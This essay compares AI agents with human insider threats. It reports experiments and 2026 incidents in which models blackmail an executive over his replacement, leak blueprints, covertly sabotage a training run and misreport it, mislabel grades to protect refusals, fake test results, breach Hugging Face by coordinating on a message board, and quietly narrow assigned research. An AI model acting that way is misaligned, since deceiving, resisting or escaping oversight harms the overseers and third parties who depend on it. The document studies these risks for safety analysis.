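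Flawed institutions may affect how persistent a motive has to be before it can do great harm, though they can't supply the missing human cases of a motive that comes and goes. Robert Citron, the elected treasurer of Orange County, California, lost $1.5 billion of public money in 1994 and bankrupted the county. Krawiec describes how little anyone checked him. The county's supervisors never asked for the monthly reports that state law required, and auditors examined his department once in four years. John Moorlach ran against him in 1994 and campaigned on the dangers of his strategy, but voters re-elected Citron by a landslide.

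Leeson had to deceive auditors, an exchange and the people in London who sent him money, which required persistent effort. Citron hid losses too, but he faced far fewer questions. In an organisation that checks even less, an occasional harmful drive that the agent did nothing to hide might do serious damage before anyone noticed.

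## Have AI agents with an insider's access caused this kind of harm?

AI agents have misused an insider's access many times in experiments and several times in real systems. No known case has done damage on the scale of the Barings collapse. The real incidents are better evidence about harm, but the experiments are better evidence about motives because researchers can change one condition and rerun the test.

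### A simulated company

An early experiment closely resembled rogue trading. In 2023 Apollo Research put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in charge of trading for a simulated firm that badly needed better results. The model received a tip about a merger that it could not legally use. In most runs it traded on the tip anyway and gave its manager a false reason for the trade. This experiment prompted Martin and Mercer's caution about attributing intent to a model.

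In June 2025 Anthropic published a much larger study of *agentic misalignment*, its name for cases where a model deliberately takes a harmful action nobody asked for. The study covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval.

In the blackmail scenario, the emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair, which Alex could use against him. In the espionage scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a rival firm asked it for confidential blueprints.

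The researchers varied two conditions. In the first, a threat of replacement, the emails announced that a newer model would take over from Alex that day. In the second, a goal conflict, the researchers usually instructed the model to serve American interests, while the emails showed the company turning towards a more global strategy. The results for seven of the 16 models, each from 100 runs, show how much these conditions mattered.

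| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The researchers also ran control versions with neither condition. No model blackmailed anyone in these, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick.

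A drive to survive can't explain all of these results. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing Kyle when the researchers removed the goal conflict, even though he was still about to replace it. In the espionage test, the emails included a guarantee that the company would not shut Alex down, and leaking the blueprints would not have increased its influence there, yet all 16 models leaked them in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 leaked them whichever of eight goals it was given, at rates from 2 per cent (for putting ethical principles first) to 84 per cent (for individual autonomy).

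Simple prohibitions reduced the harmful behaviour but did not stop it. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. An instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced leaking from 96 to 75 per cent. In a more contrived scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room and the model, acting as Alex, could cancel the call to emergency services. Seven of the ten models tested cancelled it in more than half their runs.

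The motives in these experiments were narrow and the access was broad, as in the human cases. Alex concealed less, because a blackmailer has to tell the victim about the threat and because it did its damage in one or two messages. So the scenarios resemble the insiders who did harm in a single act more than they resemble Leeson. Alex did sometimes lie, though. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automatic security alert.

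In the study's control runs, Alex handled email without blackmailing anyone. Like the Northern Bank managers, it did harm only in one situation, which in its case the researchers had created.

But the researchers had designed the situation to produce this behavior. They closed off the honest ways for Alex to reach its goal, and revised their prompts until two Claude models misbehaved more often. They also placed the important facts close together, which may have hinted that the model should use them. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an agent would do such things at a real company. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of such behavior in real use.

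The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. In a further 500 runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If what a model writes about its beliefs is reliable, this suggests that experiments could understate the problem.

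### What later training changed

Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate of zero, but the rate rose to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test. Training seems to have made blackmail in this scenario much rarer, though some of the improvement depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

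In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures. They thought up situations in which an agent might do harm, had an AI auditor simulate them, and read the transcripts. When they found a striking case, they ran the same scenario 20 times with each of about a dozen models, and another model classified the results.

In the clearest example of sabotage, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team was about to train a model in a way that would remove its internal representations of introspection. Old messages showed that the agent had objected that the model would no longer be able to withdraw its consent to training, and that the project lead had overruled it. The agent reasoned that people would notice if it cancelled the job and would restart it, so it tampered with an input to make the procedure have no effect, then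 reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved input.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authority in 19 of its 20 runs and did so covertly in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly once. The other ten models never covertly sabotaged the work in 200 runs. Open disobedience was much more common. Every model blocked or changed the work without permission in at least two of its 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13, but nearly all the models told the team.

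Twenty runs are too few to rule out occasional sabotage. A model that covertly sabotaged 14 per cent of such runs would still have a chance of

0.86²⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

of getting through 20 of them without doing so. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models. They developed this scenario mainly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version that would have provoked it.

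In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. So suspicion of a test doesn't seem to explain most of the sabotage, although the numbers are small and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

This experiment is closer to the human pattern than the blackmail was. The agent objected to one decision, used access its job gave it, and falsified the record of what it had done. Terry Childs, who withheld San Francisco's network passwords, also said he was protecting something from his managers.

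### Grading other models

Companies increasingly use AI models to grade other models, which gives the grader some of the power over records that Leeson and Iguchi had at their banks. Lynch and colleagues tested whether graders would abuse that power. They collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance, on ethical grounds. The grader only had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

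The graders were also told how their labels would be used. In one version of the instructions, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse, and Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 per cent of calls. In another version, the label "compliant" would have the bad consequence instead, and the model's error rate fell to 16.7 per cent. The same change reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent. The transcripts were identical, so the consequences of the label must have caused most of the difference.

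A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7 per cent, mainly because the model usually declined to give a label. When the researchers gave all the Claude models an explicit option to decline, the models mostly took it, but several still gave the wrong label in up to 26.7 per cent of calls.

Four models from other developers had far lower error rates in the original version, between about 1 and 14 per cent. This doesn't show that those models are more honest, because the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, and did not search equally hard for subjects on which the other models might cheat.

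The graders' only motive was to protect a certain kind of refusal, a motive many people would share. But a developer who relied on their labels would have been misinformed about what it was training its models to do. A grader also doesn't have to keep up the deception for long, because each wrong label takes effect without further action.

The remaining scenarios fit the comparison less well. In one, a company founder asked an agent to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The founder had the fraudulent motive, so the agent was more like an obedient clerk than a rogue trader. In another, an agent discovered that an AI company was publishing a misleading safety result, and managers told it to drop the matter. The agent sent confidential information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs.

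### Agents in ordinary use

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, collects cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44, mostly from before the summer of 2026. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it is a useful check on the experiments. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do, and another 24 from public documents. METR believes most of those 24 happened in real use.

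In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and tried to hide something. In five, its deception might have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. As with the collections of human cases, the list can't show how often such incidents happen. METR depends largely on what companies choose to publish, and says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

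In one widely reported case, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing graphs, rejected a change proposed by an AI agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent's aim was very narrow, but it concealed nothing and did little damage beyond distressing him and possibly harming his reputation.

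Other cases look more like carelessness. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database, the live data his service depended on, after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Nothing suggests that the agent wanted revenge, as the Akhter brothers did, and its false statement may have been a mistake. The case is good evidence that an agent with an insider's access can destroy valuable data, but weak evidence about misalignment.

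### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious public case so far seems to be the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were running on its own models, which it had been testing.

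In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it had made them less likely to refuse such work and left off the filters it uses on its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer without direct internet access, but the agents could install software from a shared internal store that was connected to the internet.

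Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents working on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in the software store.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine what followed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly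 available model.

The agents attacked Hugging Face for a minor reason. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped Hugging Face held information about the scoring program that would help them deceive the program. Wijk and colleagues had AI models analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

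The belief was false because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found the string. The agents could have submitted it and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents reached several of the company's internal computer clusters and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets its users rely on. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products. It paused some training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

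### What the agents knew and hid

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One reasoned that its own task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." A few refused to take part. Others vetoed only specific actions, such as a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of the agents did.

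The agents put more effort into falsifying records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, they deliberately faked the results of commands while testing ways to make it look as if they had solved a task properly. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small and easy to spot. Like Leeson, the agents were trying to fool an auditor, but theirs was a scoring program, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

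The investigation may have missed more serious deception because the three researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of the material. They spent six days on the investigation and had far too much to read themselves. They found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

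### Misaligned agents or a badly contained test?

On one reading of the incident, the models were misaligned. ExploitGym's instructions said that only the specified weakness counted, and nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) makes the lack of authorisation central to its account of this and other incidents that summer. Zvi calls the case misalignment in a high-stakes setting, although he thinks most of the harm was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

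OpenAI largely agrees that misalignment contributed to the attack. It identifies four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. The company also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. If OpenAI is right, the attack resulted partly from habits the model had learned before this test.

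The other reading is that OpenAI ran a dangerous test and failed to contain it. It asked models to break into software, removed the usual restraints, and gave them impossible tasks with no good way to stop. OpenAI was not running its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning on these tests. It estimates that those systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

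An internal team had early warning in late May, when it noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who dealt with a failure of the software store in early July did not know about the message board. They had the store rebuilt, which accidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Within days, agents had set up a new board.

OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. This is probably the best evidence for the second reading, since it suggests the same model would behave much better in ordinary use.

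Both readings seem to be right, as they were at Barings. Poor containment explains how the agents got so far, and the impossible tasks help explain why they started looking for ways to cheat. But neither explains why hundreds of agents continued the attack after many of them had recognised that it was outside their task. A more trustworthy model in the same test would have reported that it was stuck. The hundredfold difference suggests that the model's misalignment depended heavily on the situation, not that the model was aligned.

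The agents also resembled Leeson in what they did for a small aim. OpenAI describes some that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Sixty-six of the 100 agents in the sample expressed a broader interest in such things. Some risked failing their own tasks so that other agents could learn how to cheat. By that point, the wish to pass a test does not fully describe their motives, much as the wish to hide a loss did not fully describe Leeson's.

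The case is only partly a precedent for insider harm, though. The agents were insiders at OpenAI, which had let them use the software store, and they abused that access. But they broke into Hugging Face as outsiders. Barings, by contrast, lost its money through access that it had itself given Leeson.

### Incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A settings error had left another company's test environment connected to the internet. As at OpenAI, the models were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

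Anthropic found the three incidents, about one in 47,000 transcripts, by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It judged that the models had been misaligned within a narrow scope. Zvi draws a less comforting lesson, that Anthropic failed to notice any of this until another company's accident prompted it to look.

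In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online. According to IST, these included social engineering, which means manipulating people to get information or access. A faulty connection doesn't explain this case, although the model's safeguards were again switched off.

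In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent security incidents as a reason.

The same risk report describes a much quieter case, detailed in *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), in which several agents shared a notebook while doing AI safety research. Their task included finding new ways to bring out bad behaviour in models. One agent recognised that the research was legitimate but was uneasy about producing data that could get past safety monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones, and recorded this in the notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same.

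The automatic scores looked normal throughout, so they gave no one a reason to ask questions. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slow, read the notebook and discovered what had happened. The agent had recorded its decision in the notebook, where anyone could have read it, but had not told the people who had assigned the work.

This case did very little harm, but it may be more relevant to insider risk than the intrusions. The agents stayed within the access that Anthropic had given them and kept producing work that looked acceptable. One agent's qualms about part of a task changed what several agents did, because each trusted what an earlier agent had written.

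### How well do the real cases fit the human pattern?

| Case | Apparent aim | Access | Concealment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | To get a software change accepted | Publishing online | None | A personal attack on one volunteer |
| Replit's agent | No clear harmful aim | A live database | A false statement, perhaps by mistake | Deleted data, which the owner recovered |
| Hugging Face intrusion | To pass a test, then to help other agents cheat | OpenAI's software store; the rest by breaking in | Mostly directed at a scoring program | Stolen credentials and some private data; delays at OpenAI |
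| Shared notebook | To avoid one part of a research task | Research tools and shared notes | Not reported to staff, but written down | About three days of reduced progress |

Most of these agents had narrow aims and some had broad access, but few caused harm far out of proportion to their aims. The Hugging Face case comes closest, since the agents attacked a company to gain an advantage in a test they could already have passed. The known damage was still far smaller than the losses at Barings. The two companies affected could replace stolen credentials and rebuild computers, but they could not make the private data secret again.

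The agents also deliberately concealed less from people than rogue traders did, but this is only partly reassuring, because they often went unnoticed anyway. Leeson had to work hard to keep his secret for two and a half years, while OpenAI's agents hid very little from their overseers. An agent left the first known message in the software store on 12 May, and the security alert that led the company to understand what its agents were doing came almost ten weeks later, on 19 July. For most of that time, nobody with the authority to stop the agents understood what was in the records.

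## How do AI systems differ from human insiders?

An AI agent can have an employee's access without a career, a body or much memory of what it did the day before. Some of these differences could make it more dangerous than Leeson, and others should make it safer. Martin and Mercer draw six variables from the histories of human insiders, argue that all six apply to AI, and suggest three more.

| Variable | Human insiders | AI agents | Does it carry over? |
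|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Some mean to do harm; others are careless | Harmful behaviour can come from design, instructions or training | Partly |
| Outside influence | Spy agencies, criminals, kidnappers | The same groups, using planted text or corrupted training data | Yes |
| Covertness | The best may never be found | Fast and hard to understand, but usually recorded | Partly |
| Timing | Most turn after joining | A fault may exist before deployment or appear later | Partly |
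| Access | Tends to build up over a career | Often broad from the first day | Yes |
| Competence | Varies from person to person | The same in every copy of a model | Yes |
| Vulnerability | Debt, fear, flattery | Flattery, persuasion, hidden instructions | Yes, by different mechanisms |
| Physicality | Can act directly on objects | Mostly acts through machines and people | Not fully |
| Accountability | Can lose a job or go to prison | No agreed way to hold it responsible | No |

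Intent is the hardest variable to transfer from human insiders to AI systems. Martin and Mercer write that we can speak of a language model's intent only if we equate it with the model's design or instructions, although they allow that deceptive behaviour might emerge without either. They call models "bullshitters" that neither know nor care whether their statements are true. That description fits a model that recommends a nonexistent book much better than it fits Gemini 3.1 Pro in the simulation where it secretly tampered with a training run, because Gemini kept track of the difference between what it had done and what it reported. The team would have been equally misled whether or not this counts as intent in the human sense.

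Outsiders can influence AI agents more easily than human insiders. A spy agency has to find a human recruit with debts or a grievance, but it may only need to plant instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. Agents can also influence one another. In 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages, and some adopted the goals of others. A year earlier, Martin and Mercer had thought that AI systems generally interacted with people and not with other AI systems.

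Human insiders often gain access through *privilege creep*, in which permissions gradually build up because an organisation adds new ones and forgets to cancel old ones. An AI agent may get that access sooner, because organisations use AI partly to process more data than people can. Martin and Mercer also suggest that an agent could persuade a systems manager to give it more access by claiming it can't do its job otherwise. Leeson got cash from London in much the same way.

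Language models have no bodies, but this prevents fewer harms than one might expect. A language model could not have locked a captain out of a cockpit by hand. However, Vitek Boden released 800,000 litres of sewage by sending radio commands, and an agent connected to a control system could do the same. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that the US military already uses AI systems to identify and rank targets during live operations.

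Martin and Mercer predicted in their commentary for RUSI that AI insiders would be harder to find than human ones. In their longer paper, Martin and Mercer say only that AI insiders might be harder to find, because they are fast and strange and their training data probably includes every known insider case. The incidents of 2026 give the prediction mixed support, since OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for weeks but had left the evidence in plain view.

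### Does the threat of retirement turn a model hostile?

Several of the worst cases of human sabotage came after the insider was dismissed or feared dismissal. Martin and Mercer saw no obvious parallel in AI. They argued that current models are not self-aware, so a model is unlikely to become hostile solely because an organisation is about to decommission it.

Anthropic's blackmail experiments are strong evidence against this judgement, since several models usually resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only pressure on them, though others almost never did. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* lists such behaviour among the downsides of retiring old models, but adds that the Claude models had no other recourse in those tests. This matters because most employees who face dismissal can at least complain to someone.

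Google DeepMind found a weaker effect. In *Gram* (2026), its study of an automated auditing system, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs across 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. In one job, a model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. The sabotage rate was 6.2 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent when researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, so the threat evidently mattered. But *Gram* attributes many of its cases to "overeagerness", which includes getting carried away with a role, so the models may partly have been acting out a familiar story about a machine that resists being shut down. An agent with access to real systems could still cause damage by acting out that story.

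Martin and Mercer were therefore too confident, at least about some models. A model can respond to an email about its replacement whether or not it is aware of anything, so they were wrong to infer a lack of hostile behaviour from a lack of self-awareness. Their view still has some support, because many models don't react badly, later training has made the reaction rarer, and this evidence all comes from simulations.

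They also found it less plausible that an AI system could keep doing harm after an organisation removed it, as some former employees do. But Tim Lloyd's code destroyed Omega's files three weeks after Omega fired him, and an agent that writes software could leave similar code behind. A developer also tends to retire a model everywhere at around the same time, so if the prospect of retirement did provoke a model, it could provoke many copies at once.

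### How widely are models embedded?

How much this matters depends on where the copies work. Pistillo and colleagues describe AI spreading rapidly through the US government within six months. The Marine Corps has adopted GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform, as its standard AI service, and the Department of the Navy uses it for controlled unclassified information. Military staff can build their own agents on the platform, and those agents may handle the most sensitive unclassified data the Department of War holds. The National Security Agency reportedly uses models that are not generally available, mainly to search for exploitable weaknesses in computer systems.

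AI companies also use their models to build and check other models. Lynch and colleagues write that these companies already rely on AI to supervise AI, and expect them to do so more as models begin to produce their own successors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that models are automating some components of AI research and development, but that humans remain involved and the whole process has not sped up significantly. This is Google's assessment of its own risk, but it suggests that people still have chances to notice a fault.

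AI systems differ most clearly from human insiders when one model serves many organisations. A developer can sell the same model to a bank, the bank's auditor and the exchange where the bank trades. Several of the rogue traders were caught because someone compared their records with a source they did not control. That check would be much weaker if copies of one model kept the records, audited them and answered the auditor's questions.

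### An insider's access and an outsider's numbers

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris warns that AI workers will have an engineer's access and be as numerous as a company's users. He adds that human insiders have few chances to practise, because a company that catches an engineer testing its defences can fire him or have him arrested, while outsiders can keep trying. An AI agent that fails may start again in a new session, unless someone notices and changes something.

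Some readers replied that AI agents do not need an engineer's access. One proposal is to have one agent write code in an isolated copy of the system, another review it and a third control sensitive data. A reader guessed that an organisation could get at least 80 per cent of the benefit from 20 per cent of the access. Another argued that such restrictions suit AI better than people, because an employee who had to ask permission a thousand times for the same step would resign, while an agent can request specific database rows for each task with little delay.

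The main objection is that a single agent with broad access will probably work better and cost less, so companies will be tempted to build that instead. But companies face the same temptation with human programmers, who would ship features faster if they all had full control of the live servers, and most software firms still don't allow it. This seems to answer the objection for well-run firms. Other firms may not resist the temptation. Barings let one man run both trading and settlement, which was easier than separating the two jobs.

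A more fundamental objection is that copies of a model may share the same interests even when access is divided between them. One of Shlegeris's readers observed that your accountant and your electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to enrich themselves at your expense, but that it would be much easier if they shared a brain and were only pretending to be separate people.

### What shared weights do to the odds

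Suppose that two reviewers must approve every large payment, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. If they are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent.

Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, and whatever corrupts one also corrupts the other. The chance that both are corrupt is 1 per cent, a hundred times higher than if they were corrupted independently, and the second reviewer adds no protection. This is *correlated failure*, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because their failures share a cause.

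Real copies will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper about making AI systems reliable by having many agents reach a consensus, uses a correlation ρ that runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. If p is the chance that one agent fails, its definition implies that

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

| Correlation, ρ | Chance that both reviewers are corrupt | Compared with independent reviewers |
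|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | The same |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times as likely |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 50 times as likely |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times as likely |

Even a weak correlation therefore makes a joint failure many times more likely than if the reviewers' errors were independent, although at 0.1 the second reviewer still cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.11 per cent. The paper states that eleven agents that each err 5 per cent of the time could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 and still fail only 3.4 times in a million, but this looks like an algebraic slip. Under the paper's formula for a group, a correlation of 0.99 gives an error rate of up to 4.95 per cent, which is hardly better than using one agent. To guarantee no more than 3.4 failures in a million, the correlation would have to be less than 0.0001.

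*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often copies of a model are wrong at the same time. Three copies observed a teammate over 250 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. With Claude models, all three copies were wrong about the teammate between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. With GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio was 3.5.

Some of this overlap arises because certain teammates are hard for anyone to judge. After allowing for that, the study found that copies of GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku did not all fail together more often than expected, but copies of the more accurate Claude Opus 5.5 did so 1.66 times as often as expected. These were honest mistakes in a card game, so they are evidence that copies share blind spots, not that they share motives.

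Lynch and colleagues come closer to measuring shared motives. They repeated their grading experiment with AI auditors that had just seen another model refuse an instruction. When a "non-compliant" label would help to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors. All the errors disappeared when the researchers reversed the consequence of the label. Lynch and colleagues warn that an agent might sabotage a training run it objected to, and that a reviewer that shared the objection might not report it. They have seen each of these behaviors in simulations, but not both together.

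GPT-5.4's record suggests that reviewers from different developers would help, but their errors would not be fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models give the same wrong answers more often when they come from the same developer, share a base architecture, or are more accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance. A firm that buys models from three vendors therefore gets fewer than three independent reviews, and errors could become more correlated as models improve.

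### A thousand employees or a thousand copies

In a large workforce, correlation between agents changes how much the number of bad agents is likely to vary, but not the average. If 1,000 independent agents each have a 1 per cent chance of being bad, ten will be bad on average. The number will usually lie between 4 and 16, and the chance that none is bad is about 0.004 per cent. If the agents are perfectly correlated copies, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none is bad and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 are.

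These workforces have the same number of bad agents on average, but ten bad employees work among 990 colleagues who can report them, outvote them or repair the damage, while a thousand bad copies have no such colleagues. The independent workforce also regularly produces small scandals, from which the employer learns where the controls are weak. The copies will probably produce none, so the employer may conclude that controls are unnecessary.

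A good record is also harder to interpret for AI systems than for people. If 1,000 copies of an AI system behave well for a year, that is evidence about one character, whereas the same record from 1,000 people is evidence about 1,000. However, the copies will have met many more situations than one person could.

Copies of a model are not perfectly correlated, however, because they receive different inputs and their responses are partly random. In the scenario where Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a training run, it did so covertly in only 11 of 20 trials, although every trial began from the same situation. Copies share a tendency, but how far they act together depends on what triggers it.

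Suppose, for example, that 2 per cent of cases trigger a harmful tendency in a model, and that a copy faced with such a case acts on it half the time. Any one reviewer then fails in

0.02 × 0.5 = 1 per cent

of cases. If two copies review the same case, both fail in

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 per cent

of cases. That is half the figure for perfect correlation but still 50 times the figure for independent reviewers. If the copies work on unrelated cases, their failures will be scattered, much like those of separate employees. The dangerous triggers are the ones that reach many copies together, such as a date, a news event or a message on a shared board. This gives context-dependent misalignment a route to large-scale harm that a human being with an occasional bad impulse doesn't have.

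### Speed, and nothing to lose

Leeson needed two and a half years to ruin Barings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. One of Shlegeris's readers argued that many protections against human error slow people down by requiring a colleague to approve an action before anyone can do much damage. If an agent acts within seconds, a reviewer who reads its log the next morning can only explain the damage.

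The same reader thought that people hold back partly because they would suffer socially for harming their group. Employees may also lose their careers or go to prison. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether AI could be meaningfully accountable, or who should answer for its actions in the meantime. Other readers disagreed over whether this matters. One said that employees behave with the expectation that they will keep dealing with the same employer, while most current agents have no lasting identity or reputation to protect. Another replied that an organisation can already remove an underperforming model from a task, just as it can fire a person.

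Deterrence surely keeps many people honest, and its absence is a disadvantage of AI systems. But fear for their careers probably also led Leeson to hide his losses and Lubitz to hide his illness. An AI agent has no career to protect, so it lacks that reason to conceal an early mistake.

OpenAI's agents had no salaries or reputations to lose, but some still faked evidence to pass a test. Training can substitute for the fear of such losses, because an agent may learn to hide failures if developers reward it for appearing successful.

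### Memory that anyone can read

Leeson remembered his secret from one day to the next. An AI agent typically begins a new session with no memory of earlier ones, except for what its developers provide or what it saved in notes. This makes a long deception harder to sustain, and an agent that relies on notes has to leave them where other people may be able to read them.

An agent may need little memory to act on a grievance, as Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario shows. Gemini began with a short prompt and a minimal log of earlier events. It searched the team's messages, found objections it had supposedly made before and the project lead's decision to restrict its posting, and continued the dispute. The researchers had invented this history, so Gemini had never formed the grievance it acted on. In a real organisation, every new instance that read old messages could pick up a grievance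 from them.

Agents' notes can also survive an attempt to clear them. When OpenAI accidentally erased its agents' message board, the agents set up another within days. Even so, investigators could later read some 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, whereas those investigating Leeson lacked his cooperation and many of the Singapore documents.

### Can people read what a model is thinking?

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives investigators a record of the model's apparent thinking. In one run, Gemini wrote that the key was "to intervene subtly", which few human saboteurs would write down. But written reasoning may not reflect what determines a model's behaviour, and training can make it less informative.

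Google published a clear example in October 2026, in a report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The report describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, which in effect penalised it for mentioning shortcuts. Language about shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while features of the model's solutions associated with taking shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

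If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones became about four times as common:

1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1.

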